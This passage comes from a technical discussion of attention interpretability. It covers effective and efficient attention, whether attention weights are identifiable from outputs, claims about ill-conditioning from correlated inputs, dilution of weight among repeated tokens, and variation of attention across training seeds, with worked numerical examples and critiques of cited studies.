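Suppose the weights in the example were (0.845, 0, 0.155). The projection onto (1, −1, 0) is (0.422, −0.422, 0), and subtracting it gives (0.422, 0.422, 0.155). Any other split of the 0.845 between the first two weights gives the same result. The head's actual weights were already evenly split, so the subtraction doesn't change them.

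The effective weight of token j can also be written as tⱼ · c, where tⱼ is row j of T and c is a single vector for all tokens that depends only on T and the head's output. In the example, c is (0.422, 0.155). The queries and keys affect the effective weights only through the head's output. If the head had given token 1 a weight of 0.835 and token 2 only 0.010, both would still have an effective weight of 0.422. A token can therefore have a large effective weight even when the head gave it almost no weight, if its value vector resembles those of tokens the head did use.

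Brunner and colleagues describe effective attention as the part of the weights that affects the output. Projection does give such a part, but so do other ways of splitting the weights. For example, (0.422, 0.422, 0.155) splits into (0.845, 0, 0.155), which produces the whole output, and (−0.422, 0.422, 0), which contributes nothing. Of all the weights that give the same output, projection picks those with the smallest sum of squares. This is a convenient convention, but the model doesn't determine this choice.

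In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts grew beyond that length. In effective attention, the large average weight on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared, which fits the finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that separators have short value vectors. But this correction also depends on the length of the text. In a text of 50 tokens, a separator would normally keep its full weight, however short its value vector, because there is no null space to remove.

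### The comparison in BERT

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested whether effective attention leads to different interpretations than standard attention. They trained BERT on five language tasks and computed effective attention with a singular value decomposition of each head's value matrix. They then sorted the attention maps by visual pattern, using a neural network trained on 400 hand-labelled maps. Vertical stripes mostly indicate attention to separator and classification tokens, and blocks indicate attention within each of two sentences.

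| Task | Maps with vertical stripes: raw | Effective | Maps with blocks: raw | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 43.1% | 14.3% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 46.7% | 16.6% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| QNLI (question answering) | 43.1% | 8.5% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 17.6% | 15.4% | 38.5% | 33.8% |
| STS-B (similarity) | 37.3% | 14.2% | 4.0% | 36.0% |

With effective attention, stripes were much rarer and blocks much more common on every task except SST-2. Sun and Marasović also found that, in the classification token's last-layer weights, weight shifted from separators and punctuation to nouns, verbs and pronouns on every task except SST-2. The classification token kept its weight, although Brunner and colleagues had seen it lose weight in a single example. Based on these results, Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention for studying how transformers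 work.

Some of these figures are puzzling. Texts in MRPC, the dataset Brunner and colleagues used to measure mixing, average 58 tokens. At that length, raw and effective attention should normally be identical, yet the share of striped maps fell by almost two thirds. Sun and Marasović set a maximum length of 128 tokens. If they padded shorter texts, the padding tokens would have added rows to the value matrix and created a null space that the texts themselves lack. Four of the five pattern shares for raw attention are also identical for RTE and QNLI, which may be a copying error. The network that sorted the maps was also trained on raw attention, which, unlike effective attention, never has negative weights.

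Even if the figures are right, they don't show that effective attention is more faithful than raw attention. Effective attention looks more plausible because it highlights nouns and verbs rather than separators. But replacing raw attention with effective attention leaves the output unchanged by construction, so no measurement of the output can show which is more faithful.

### Could the head have produced the alternatives?

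Brunner and colleagues allowed any weights that are positive and sum to 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues object that a head computes its weights from queries and keys, so alternative weights should count only if queries and keys could produce them.

If tokens 1 and 2 enter the head with identical vectors, they have identical keys and receive identical scores, so the softmax must give them equal weights. If their input vectors differ but their value vectors are the same, their keys may also differ, so the head may give them unequal weights.

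For longer texts, an attention head typically can't produce arbitrary alternative weights, because the scores they require have too high a rank. The matrix of scores, QKᵀ, has a rank of at most d_k, the number of components in a key, which is usually 64. Taking logarithms of a set of weights recovers its scores, up to a constant for each row. For arbitrary weights over n tokens, the rank of these scores is typically at least n − 1, which exceeds a d_k of 64 when n is above 65. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed 1,000 random alternatives for each of a sample of IMDb reviews with 66 to 128 tokens. All the alternatives required scores of a higher rank than the head could produce.

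The experiment was almost certain to give this result, because random matrices almost always have full rank. It doesn't rule out alternatives of lower rank, and counting equations and unknowns suggests that they exist. If the keys change slightly, adjusting each token's query can usually restore the output, because the query and the averaged value vector each have 64 components, which gives as many unknowns as equations. In texts of more than 65 tokens, most such changes alter the weights. When keys have fewer than half as many components as values, the equations outnumber the unknowns even if all queries and keys can change. This supports a weaker claim by Bhardwaj and colleagues, that smaller keys make the weights more identifiable.

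*On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, 2021) gives another reason not to rely on the rank limit. Given suitable inputs, a fixed attention head can approximate any sparse pattern of weights, and the required vector size grows only logarithmically with the length of the text.

Requiring the same query and key matrices to work for every text is much more restrictive. Suppose a first-layer head receives only two tokens, with different value vectors. Its output lies on the line between those vectors, and from its position on the line we can calculate the weights and therefore the difference between the two scores. With enough pairs, we could calculate all the score differences, which also determine the weights in longer texts.

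Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, conjectured that a similar result holds for deep attention networks and proved it for one layer. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proves it for softmax networks of any depth, apart from exceptional cases. The networks have one head per layer and no mask, residual connections or feed-forward steps, so the proof does not cover a full transformer. For these networks, different attention weights can give the same output on a single text, but the outputs for all possible inputs together determine the weights.

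The scores are harder to recover in practice because their effect on the output can be very small. If the token vectors differ from one another by about 0.1, the scores affect the average output vector on the order of 10⁻² for the first layer, 10⁻⁶ for the second, and 10⁻¹⁸ for the third.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also redesigned the head to remove the null space. They gave value vectors 512 components, as many as the longest text had tokens, and added the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. With this design, the null space stayed empty for texts of up to about 380 tokens. In longer texts, some value vectors were combinations of others, which they attribute to words having similar meanings.

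With 64-component keys, the redesigned model classified 87.7 per cent of IMDb reviews correctly, and the ordinary model 80.3 per cent. With single-component keys, the scores were 88.8 and 88.4 per cent. On all ten datasets, the ordinary model with single-component keys was within half a percentage point of its best accuracy. These tasks depend so little on queries and keys that the results can't show whether the redesign would harm a large language model. For a context of a million tokens, the redesign would also require the enormous vectors that Joshi and colleagues describe.

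### Negative weights

The weights in effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that people can't easily interpret such weights as a mixture of tokens. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only the part of the weights that affects neither their sum nor the output. The remaining weights therefore sum to 1, and Naim and Asher claim to prove that they are never negative.

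The proof fails when there are more than two tokens. Suppose three tokens have scalar values of 0, 1 and 2, and the head gives them weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so its output is 0.15.

| | Token 1 (value 0) | Token 2 (value 1) | Token 3 (value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Effective attention | 0 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Efficient attention | 0.758 | 0.333 | −0.092 |
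| Range of valid weights with the same output | 0.850 to 0.925 | 0 to 0.150 | 0 to 0.075 |

The first three rows all give an output of 0.15. Efficient attention has a negative weight on token 3, and its weights on all three tokens fall outside the range of valid weights. Effective attention drops token 1, which contributes nothing to the output, while efficient attention gives it the largest weight. Efficient attention can thus preserve a sink that effective attention would remove.

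Naim and Asher tested their method on text classifiers with a single attention layer, not on transformers. Replacing raw attention with efficient attention hardly changed the predictions, as expected from the algebra. They also report that the original models and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models have nearly the same efficient attention. This second result follows from the algebra only if both sets of weights average the same vectors, but the adversarial models have their own hidden states.

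### What remains determined

Even when the weights are not identifiable, they are an exact record of what the head mixed, but it is unclear what they mean for the output. If two copies of a word have the same value vector, and a head gives one a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.2, the difference between the weights does not affect the head's output.

In the three-token example, tokens 1 and 2 could each have any weight from 0 to 0.845 without changing the output, as long as their weights add up to 0.845. Token 3's weight must be 0.155. The heat map can therefore support a claim about how much the pair contributed to the head's output, but not about how much each token in the pair contributed. For any token or group of tokens, linear programming can calculate the range of weights compatible with the output, as in the last row of the table. If the range is narrow, the output determines that weight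 closely, even though the full set of weights is not identifiable.

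## Correlated inputs and near-singular matrices: where ill-conditioning enters

When two tokens have identical value vectors, a head's output does not show how the head split its weight between them. Correlated inputs might also make the attention weights themselves numerically unstable, so that a tiny change in the input, or a rounding error, could produce a very different heat map. In *Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, a review of interpretability methods for genomics, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) claim that multicollinearity can make attention weights unstable, and they offer a proof. They use the term to mean that several positions in a DNA sequence may be associated with the same biological feature.

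The proof does not establish this. It shows that collinear keys can form a singular matrix (one without an inverse), but attention never inverts that matrix. Ill-conditioning does arise when inferring the attention weights from a head's output.

### The proof, line by line

In the argument, n is the number of tokens and kᵢ is the key of token i.

1. The attention scores are S = QKᵀ.
2. Input features are often collinear, so some key is a linear combination of the others: kᵢ = Σ cⱼkⱼ + β.
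3. Let C = KᵀK. Because the keys are linearly dependent, K has a rank below n, and so does C.
4. C therefore has a determinant of 0. None of its eigenvalues can be negative, so the smallest is 0.
5. The norm of a matrix (its largest singular value) is the square root of the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, of the matrix's product with its own transpose. The norm of its inverse is 1 divided by the square root of the smallest, λ_min.
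6. The condition number is √λ_max / √λ_min, which tends to infinity. Wang and colleagues describe this as a "potential risk of numerical instability".

Some of these lines need repair. The proof doesn't define β. If β is a non-zero remainder, the keys need not be linearly dependent. For example, (1, 0) and (1, e) are independent for any non-zero e. If β is 0, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, so the inverse in line 5 does not exist and the condition number is already infinite. The condition number tends to infinity when the keys are near-copies and β shrinks towards 0.

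The notation also changes between lines 1 and 3. The keys must be the rows of K for QKᵀ to contain the score of every pair of tokens. KᵀK then has as many rows and columns as a key has components, usually 64. Its rank is always below n in a text of more than 64 tokens, so we learn little about the matrix from a rank below n. The argument works only if the keys are the columns of K, so that KᵀK contains the dot product of every pair of keys.

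These faults are easy to correct, but the step from line 6 to the attention weights is not. The scores appear only in line 1, and the softmax and the weights never appear in the proof. Wang and colleagues also report no experiment that changes a collinear input slightly and measures how much the weights change. Their conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that a large condition number makes any calculation unstable.

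### Why singular keys don't make the weights unstable

The assumption holds in linear regression, where collinearity is a familiar problem. Regression chooses coefficients b to fit a target y from inputs X:

b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

If two inputs are nearly the same, XᵀX is nearly singular, and inverting it greatly amplifies small errors in y. The data determine the sum of the two coefficients well but the individual coefficients poorly.

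Attention multiplies queries by keys, takes exponentials and divides by their total. The keys are known, so the model has nothing to solve for. An example with two tokens and two-component keys shows the effect of a large condition number. Suppose the query is (√2, √2), and its first component then rises by 1 per cent while its second falls by 1 per cent.

| Keys | Condition number | Weights before | Weights after |
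|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5000, 0.5000 | 0.5050, 0.4950 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) | about 200 | 0.4975, 0.5025 | 0.4975, 0.5025 |

The weights of the near-copies change by about 0.000025, while those of the perpendicular keys change by 0.005, 200 times as much. Similar keys make the weights more stable here because a change in the query shifts both scores almost equally, and the softmax depends only on the difference between them.

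The softmax depends on absolute differences between scores, so a large relative change in the scores can have little effect on the attention weights. This answers a possible defense of the proof, that a condition number also limits the relative error of a multiplication. If a query is almost perpendicular to every key, all the scores are close to 0, and a small change in the query can change them by a large proportion. But doubling a score from 0.001 to 0.002 multiplies its exponential by only 1.001.

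The proof would also imply that attention weights are unstable when the inputs are uncorrelated. The token-by-token product of the keys has rank at most the number of components in a key, so it is singular whenever the text has more tokens than that. For a BERT head with 64-component keys and a text of 512 tokens, at least 448 of the 512 eigenvalues are 0, even if the tokens are unrelated. If a zero eigenvalue made the weights unstable, almost every head would be unstable on almost every long text.

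DNA is an even more extreme case, because a model whose tokens are single nucleotides has only four different starting vectors. Without position information, the keys in its first layer have a rank of at most 4 for any sequence. Each token there gives the same weight to every A in the sequence, and this pattern is stable despite the low rank.

Correlation across a dataset is also different from similarity between vectors in one input. Suppose that position 10 of a DNA sequence is A exactly when position 40 is T. The two positions are perfectly correlated across sequences, but the vectors for A and T may be quite different. Conversely, two positions that vary independently can both hold an A in a particular sequence and so start from the same vector. The proof concerns linear dependence between keys in a single input. The biological associations that Wang and colleagues have in mind are correlations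 across many sequences, which neither imply such dependence nor follow from it.

### How far the weights can move

Two tokens' weights differ by a factor that depends on the distance between their keys. If αᵢ is the weight of token i and q is the query, then

α₁ / α₂ = exp(q · (k₁ − k₂) / √d)

A query with 64 components of variance 1 has a length of about 8, which is also √d. If the keys are 0.1 apart, the exponent lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so neither weight exceeds the other by more than about 11 per cent. In the three-token example, raising token 2's score from 1 to 1.01 gives the first two tokens weights of 0.421 and 0.425.

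Small changes in the scores also have a limited effect on the weights. If token i's score rises slightly, its weight αᵢ grows at a rate of αᵢ(1 − αᵢ), which never exceeds 1/4, and the weight αⱼ of any other token j falls at a rate of αᵢαⱼ. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that the effect remains limited when all the scores change at once.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* starts with a change of length 1 in the attention scores. The effect on the attention weights, measured in the direction of that change, equals the variance of the change's entries, with each token's attention weight as the probability of its entry. The entries of a vector of length 1 differ by at most √2, and numbers within a range r have a variance of at most r²/4, so the effect is at most 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) extends this bound to other ways of measuring length.

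The softmax comes closest to this limit when two tokens share nearly all the weight equally, as two copies can. Even then, raising one score by 0.01 and lowering the other by 0.01 changes the weights only from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.505 and 0.495. If the change comes from the query, similar keys reduce the effect further, because token i's weight changes at the rate

αᵢ(kᵢ − k̄) / √d

where k̄ is the average of the keys under the attention weights. If near-copies hold almost all the weight, each of their keys is close to this average, and the rate is close to 0.

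There is one situation in which the weights of near-copies can change sharply. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, consider two tokens with the same score x, and then make one score slightly too high and the other slightly too low. With an error of 1 per cent in each direction, the weights become:

| Score of both tokens | Weights after the error |
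|---|---|
| 2 | 0.510, 0.490 |
| 20 | 0.599, 0.401 |
| 200 | 0.982, 0.018 |

The same relative error is a larger absolute error when the scores are large, so the number format matters. Rounding to BF16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, can change a number by up to 0.4 per cent. Rounding two scores of 200 by that much in opposite directions would turn an even split of attention into 83 and 17 per cent. With 32-bit numbers, the weights would change by less than 0.00001.

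Long queries can separate near-copies. If the query in the earlier example were 50 times as long, keys 0.1 apart could receive weights that differ by a factor of almost 150. A heat map could then switch from one near-copy to the other after a small change in their keys, though the head's output would hardly change if the near-copies' value vectors were also similar. This instability comes from the size of the scores and affects two unrelated tokens with equal scores just as much.

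### Keys, scores, weights and values

The word "ill-conditioned" can apply to four different matrices in an attention head, with different consequences.

| Matrix | What near-singularity implies | What it does not imply |
|---|---|---|
| Keys, K | Some scores are almost fixed combinations of others, or some changes in the query hardly affect the scores | Unstable weights |
| Scores, QKᵀ | The scores vary in fewer directions than there are tokens | A near-singular weight matrix |
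| Weights, A | The outputs don't determine the value vectors accurately | Inaccurate weights |
| Values, V | Very different weights can give nearly the same output | An output that is sensitive to the weights |

Collinear keys limit which combinations of scores are possible. If the third key is the sum of the first two, the third score is the sum of the first two scores for every query, so if the first two scores are 1 and 2, the third must be 3.

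The score matrix is singular in any text with more tokens than a key has components, but the softmax can remove the singularity. Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional queries of 0, 1 and 2 and keys of 0, 1 and 2. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so the score matrix has rank 1. After the softmax, the rows of weights are (0.333, 0.333, 0.333), (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) and (0.016, 0.117, 0.867), which form a matrix of rank 3. If two tokens are exact copies, their columns remain equal after the softmax, so the weight matrix is still singular.

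The weight matrix A can be singular even when every weight in it is precise. If all the scores are 0, each of the n tokens gives every token a weight of 1/n. The rows of A are then identical, so A has rank 1. Every output is the average of the value vectors, which isn't enough to recover them individually. But the weights are exactly 1/n, and small changes in the scores hardly affect them.

The value matrix is different because people do try to infer attention weights from outputs. A large condition number in this matrix has the effect that Wang and colleagues attribute to collinear keys.

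### Recovering the weights from the output

In the three-token example, the value vectors are (1, 0), (1, e) and (0, 1). Suppose someone knows these vectors and the head's output (y₁, y₂), but not the weights. The output gives two equations, and the fact that the weights sum to 1 gives a third:

w₁ + w₂ = y₁

e·w₂ + w₃ = y₂

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

The solution for token 3 is w₃ = 1 − y₁, which does not involve e. For token 2, it is

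w₂ = (y₁ + y₂ − 1) / e

Dividing by a small e magnifies any error in the output. The three equations correspond to the value matrix with an added column of ones. This matrix has a determinant with absolute value e, and its condition number is about 53 at e = 0.1 and grows roughly as 5.3/e as e shrinks.

The table compares this inverse calculation with the forward one. The forward column shows how far the output moves if all of token 2's weight, 0.422, goes to token 1. The last column shows the error in token 2's inferred weight if y₂ is wrong by 0.001.

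| e | Condition number | Forward: change in output | Inverse: error in token 2's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 0.422 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 0.042 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | about 530 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

As the two tokens become more alike, moving weight between them changes the output less, so it is harder to infer from the output how the head divided its weight. The model computes the weights before the output, so it never needs to solve these equations. Researchers face the problem when they search for alternative weights or fit weights to a model's outputs. It also affects methods that remove the part of the weights with no effect on the output, such as the efficient attention of Naim and Asher. With e = 0, that method would even out weights of 0.845 and 0 on the first two tokens, but with e = 0.001 it would leave them unchanged, because moving weight between the two then has a tiny effect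 on the output. The results for near-copies therefore depend on how small an effect the software treats as zero.

The head coefficients that Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted to ablation results have a similar weakness. If two heads produce nearly the same weights on every text, increasing one head's coefficient and decreasing the other's hardly affects the fit. Some older methods for predicting protein structure invert a covariance matrix, which correlated inputs can make nearly singular. Training also fits parameters to data, so correlated inputs may cause separate training runs to produce models with different attention weights, even though each model computes its own weights stably.

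### Dilution among copies

Copies of a token distort a heat map in a predictable way. If a text contains only two tokens, with scores of 1 and 0, their weights are 0.731 and 0.269. Adding a copy of the first token gives the weights in the three-token example. Each of the two identical tokens receives 0.422, which is 0.309 less than the first token had before, while their combined weight rises to 0.845. The table continues the calculation for more copies.

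| Copies of the first token | Weight of each copy | Total for the copies | Weight of the other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.422 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.186 | 0.931 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.965 | 0.035 |

Each additional copy of the repeated token moves the head's output closer to that token's value vector. But a heat map that highlights only weights above 0.2 would show the token when it occurs once or twice and omit it when it occurs five times. A reader who compares single cells would wrongly conclude that the token had become less important to the output.

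The large change in the weights comes from adding a token, which adds another exponential to the softmax denominator. This is not numerical instability, because the same input always gives the same weights, and a slight change in a copy changes them only slightly.

Adding the weights of the copies corrects the heat map. For near-copies, the sum is meaningful only if their value vectors are also similar. Tokens with similar keys receive similar weights, but if their value vectors differ, they contribute different content, so their combined weight doesn't describe a single contribution. Two inputs that are merely correlated across a dataset may have neither similar keys nor similar values, in which case there is no reason to merge them.

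### Conditioning as a problem for training

Other researchers study the conditioning of attention to train models faster or more reliably. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the direction in which the training loss curves most steeply, so it progresses slowly in the flattest directions. The more the curvature differs between directions, the more steps it needs. Ill-conditioning can therefore slow training even if the model computes every attention weight accurately.

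Saratchandran and Lucey (2025), in *Enhancing Transformers Through Conditioned Embedded Tokens*, connect the conditioning of attention to that of its inputs. Let X be the matrix of token vectors entering the first layer, W_V the learned matrix that produces the values, and κ the condition number. They show that

κ(head output) ≤ κ(A) × κ(X) × κ(W_V)

The result assumes that the head's output has full rank. It gives some support to the idea that collinear tokens affect attention, since near-duplicate tokens can make κ(X) very large. But it bounds the condition number of the output matrix and does not concern errors in the weights. The bound is also only an upper bound, so a large κ(X) does not guarantee an ill-conditioned output.

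To reduce κ(X), they propose a correction that raises every singular value of X by the largest one, σ₁. If the smallest was σₖ, the new condition number is 2σ₁/(σ₁ + σₖ), which is at most 2. Computing this correction exactly takes a lot of computation, so in their experiments they used a simpler one that adds a constant to the first component of the first token, the second component of the second token, and so on. Two copies of a word then have different vectors because they are at different positions.

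| Model and test | Original | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, accuracy on ImageNet | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| Crammed BERT, average score on GLUE language tasks | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| GPT-2, perplexity on TinyStories | 11.2 | 10.1 |

The improvement in GPT-2 may be smaller than this. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and the reported losses of 2.41 and 2.36 correspond to perplexities of about 11.1 and 10.6. Saratchandran and Lucey acknowledge that they have not proved that better conditioning causes the improvement in training. Their experiments measure accuracy, perplexity and condition numbers, but not faithfulness. More distinct value vectors would make the weights easier to recover from the output, but that wouldn't show whether the final prediction depends on the tokens with the largest weights.

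Later work pursues the same goal through the learned matrices. *Spectral Conditioning of Attention Improves Transformer Performance* (2026) and *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) aim to improve the conditioning of the layer's Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the layer's output with respect to the query, key and value matrices. The second paper does this by starting those matrices at better-conditioned values. *Preconditioned Attention* (2026) bounds the condition number of a head's output in terms of the head's values.

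### Sensitivity bounds and rank collapse

Budzinskiy and colleagues address numerical stability directly, by calculating how rounding errors and small input changes pass through a transformer. Their limit on the sensitivity of one attention head has the form

sensitivity ≤ ‖W_V‖ × (1 + M × L²)

Here L is the length of the longest token vector, and M grows with the size of the query and key matrices. This form relies on the softmax's own sensitivity, as they measure it, never exceeding 1. The formula contains no inverse and no smallest singular value, so a nearly singular key matrix cannot make the limit large. The limit also doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Copying a token leaves it unchanged because the copy has the same length as the original, so L stays the same.

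They also find that rounding inside the softmax causes little error. Software usually subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, to avoid numbers too large to store. This can increase sensitivity to errors in the scores at most fourfold. For a million tokens of which 100 hold nearly all the weight, they estimate that 32-bit arithmetic loses about two decimal digits of accuracy, leaving a relative error of roughly 0.001 per cent. These results concern numerical accuracy, and accurately computed weights may still not explain the model's output faithfully.

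An attention matrix can also become nearly singular when the inputs are uncorrelated. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2025) study untrained transformers with random parameters. They find a gap between the two largest singular values of the attention matrix, which leads to what they call rank collapse in width as the context grows.

A simplified calculation shows why. Each row of weights sums to 1, so the largest singular value is at least 1. If the weights vary randomly around 1/n with a standard deviation of 1/n, the second largest is about 2/√n, or 0.2 for 100 tokens and 0.02 for 10,000. The matrix then does little more than average the value vectors, so different tokens receive similar outputs.

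According to Nait Saada and colleagues, this worsens the better-known rank collapse in depth, in which the vectors of all tokens converge over successive layers. Initially unrelated tokens could then have nearly collinear keys and values in later layers. The weights would be nearly equal, and the output would carry little information about any differences between the tokens. Sinks may limit this convergence, as Barbero and colleagues argue.

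Nait Saada and colleagues propose removing the outlying part of the matrix to improve the flow of signals and gradients. One way is to subtract 1/n from every weight. Each row then sums to 0 and usually contains negative numbers, so its entries are no longer shares of an average, which can make a heat map of them harder to read.

Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, find a form of ill-conditioning that depends on differences between tokens. They subtract a head's output from the current token's vector and ask when someone could recover the vector from the remainder. If vectors are single numbers and each token's value is the token itself, the remainder changes with the current token at the rate

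1 − a × (variance of the attended values)

The variance uses the attention weights as probabilities, and a is the product of the query and key parameters. Recovery fails when this rate reaches 0, which cannot happen if a is negative. For example, suppose a = 1 and two tokens have equal weights. If their values are 1 and 1.1, the variance is 0.0025 and the rate is 0.9975, so recovery is easy. If their values are 0 and 2, the variance is 1 and the rate is 0, so recovery fails.

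In this setting, near-copies keep the calculation well-conditioned, and attending to very different values can make it singular. Agarwal and colleagues turn this result into a training penalty and report that it makes models more robust to changes in their inputs. However, a robust model's attention weights could still be a poor guide to which tokens its output depends on.

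## How weights on correlated inputs vary between training runs

A trained model computes its attention weights stably even when its inputs are correlated, but a second model trained on the same data may compute different weights. A number called the seed determines each training run's random starting parameters and the random order of its examples. If two inputs carry the same information, the data may not determine how a model should divide its weight between them, so the division can depend on the seed. Linear regression has a simpler version of this problem, with an exact formula.

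### What regression leaves undecided

Suppose a regression predicts y from two inputs, each with variance 1, whose correlation is r. With n data points and noise of variance σ² in y, the variance of each fitted coefficient from one dataset to the next is

σ² / (n(1 − r²))

Statisticians call 1/(1 − r²) the variance inflation factor. It is 5.3 at r = 0.9 and 50 at r = 0.99. The table gives variances as multiples of σ²/n.

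| Correlation r | Each coefficient | Sum of the two | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.05 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1.005 | 200 |

As the correlation rises, the sum of the coefficients becomes easier to estimate, but their difference becomes much harder to estimate. Predictions barely change, because inputs that rise and fall together contribute mainly through the sum. For new data with the same correlation, errors in the coefficients add 2σ²/n to the average squared error, regardless of r. They add more when the new inputs don't follow that correlation, for example when the first input is high and the second is low.

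Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, extend the analysis to many inputs using the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix. The smaller an eigenvalue, the more the coefficients fluctuate along its eigenvector. One of their datasets describes 21,263 superconducting materials by 81 properties, many strongly correlated. The fitted coefficients fluctuated between samples of the data and swung between positive and negative for physically similar properties. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, suppressed these swings. But the pattern of coefficients can still change with the strength of the penalty while accuracy stays nearly the same, so the pattern partly reflects the analyst's choice of penalty.

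### From regression coefficients to attention weights

In the previous section's DNA example, position 10 is A exactly when position 40 is T. Suppose a head has to recognise sequences with this pair, and let its output be

f = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂

where α₁ and α₂ are its weights on positions 10 and 40, which sum to 1. The number u₁ is +1 if position 10 holds an A and −1 otherwise, and u₂ does the same for a T at position 40. The two numbers always agree in the training data, so f is +1 for sequences with the pair and −1 for all others, however the head splits its weight.

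Once the head has reached this point, training no longer changes the split. The derivative of f with respect to position 10's score is α₁(u₁ − f), which is 0 because u₁ equals f. The final split therefore depends on earlier training, which varies with the seed. A small early lead can grow because, while training is adjusting u₁ and u₂, it changes them in proportion to α₁ and α₂. The position with more weight becomes useful sooner and then gains still more weight.

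As in regression, the data determine the combined contribution of correlated inputs but not how it is divided among them. The variance inflation formula doesn't carry over, because it applies to least-squares coefficients, which are the same for every example and can take any value. An attention head computes new weights for each input and keeps them between 0 and 1. Two attention models can also differ even when trained on the same data, whereas least squares has a single solution for a given dataset unless the inputs are exactly collinear. The variance of least-squares coefficients therefore describes how they would change with new data.

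Exact copies of an input make regression coefficients hardest to determine, but attention must give identical vectors equal weights. The division of attention weight between two inputs is least constrained when they have different vectors but carry the same information, as the A and the T do.

### Retraining text classifiers

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained LSTM and convolutional classifiers with attention ten times each, changing only the seed. Accuracy on IMDb had a standard deviation of about one percentage point between runs, but across their experiments, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important words differed on average. They found similar patterns when they ranked words by gradients or with LIME, so those explanations also depend on the seed. *SEAT* (2022) also reports that ordinary attention is unstable across seeds. However,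 the weights in Wiegreffe and Pinter's seed test hardly changed on SST.

None of these experiments isolates correlation as the cause, because researchers can't tell from natural text which words a model needs. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by making articles the only words that predicted the label. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A model that ignored the articles would be right about half the time, but their bidirectional LSTM with attention exceeded 97 per cent accuracy.

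In a second version, only the articles in the first half of a review matched its label. Those in the second half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. A third version reversed the two halves. Zhou and colleagues trained 11 models on each version, and all of them were over 97 per cent accurate. The table shows the mean share of attention and its standard deviation between runs, with the share of all words in brackets.

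| Articles that match the label | Attention on those articles | Attention on the random articles | Attention on other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 ± 2.4% (7.9%) | none present | 89.7 ± 2.4% (92.1%) |
| First half only | 15.9 ± 25.7% (4.1%) | 5.9 ± 4.0% (3.8%) | 78.2 ± 24.7% (92.1%) |
| Second half only | 12.0 ± 8.4% (3.8%) | about 12.6% (4.1%) | 75.4 ± 16.7% (92.1%) |

When all the articles matched, their share of the attention was barely larger than their share of the words. When only the second half of them matched, the random articles received about as much attention as the useful ones, although the random ones contained no information about the label.

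The first model trained on the first-half version attended almost exclusively to the useful articles, but this pattern did not persist in the ten further runs. Training only the first model would have suggested that attention works well as an explanation. A share of about 8 per cent in ten runs and 93 per cent in the other would produce roughly the mean and standard deviation in the table.

The combined share of attention on a review's useful articles probably varies so much because the mixing described in earlier sections lets an LSTM attend to other words instead. The useful articles are all the same word, so they are perfectly correlated with each other, but that could explain only why a model gives more weight to one of them than another.

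### Hidden states that point the same way

If an LSTM's hidden states are nearly alike, their weighted average hardly depends on the weights, so training only weakly favors one set of weights over another. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* measures this similarity by conicity, which is the average cosine similarity between each hidden state in a text and the mean of all the states. A conicity of 1 means all the states point in the same direction.

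The baseline depends on the length of the text. For n perpendicular vectors of equal length, conicity is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two words, 0.23 for 19 and 0.02 for 2,000. Ordinary LSTMs had conicities between 0.43 and 0.77 across 12 datasets, well above what random directions would give.

The study adds a multiple of the conicity to the training loss to make the states more diverse. The table compares ordinary LSTMs with LSTMs trained this way, and gives the accuracy of a network that processes each word without context.

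| Dataset | Conicity of random vectors | Conicity: ordinary | Diverse | Accuracy: ordinary | Diverse | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 81.8% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| IMDb | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.5% | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| Yelp | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 95.6% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| Amazon | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 87.9% |
| Anaemia | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 88.5% | 90.1% | 88.3% |
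| Diabetes | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 92.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

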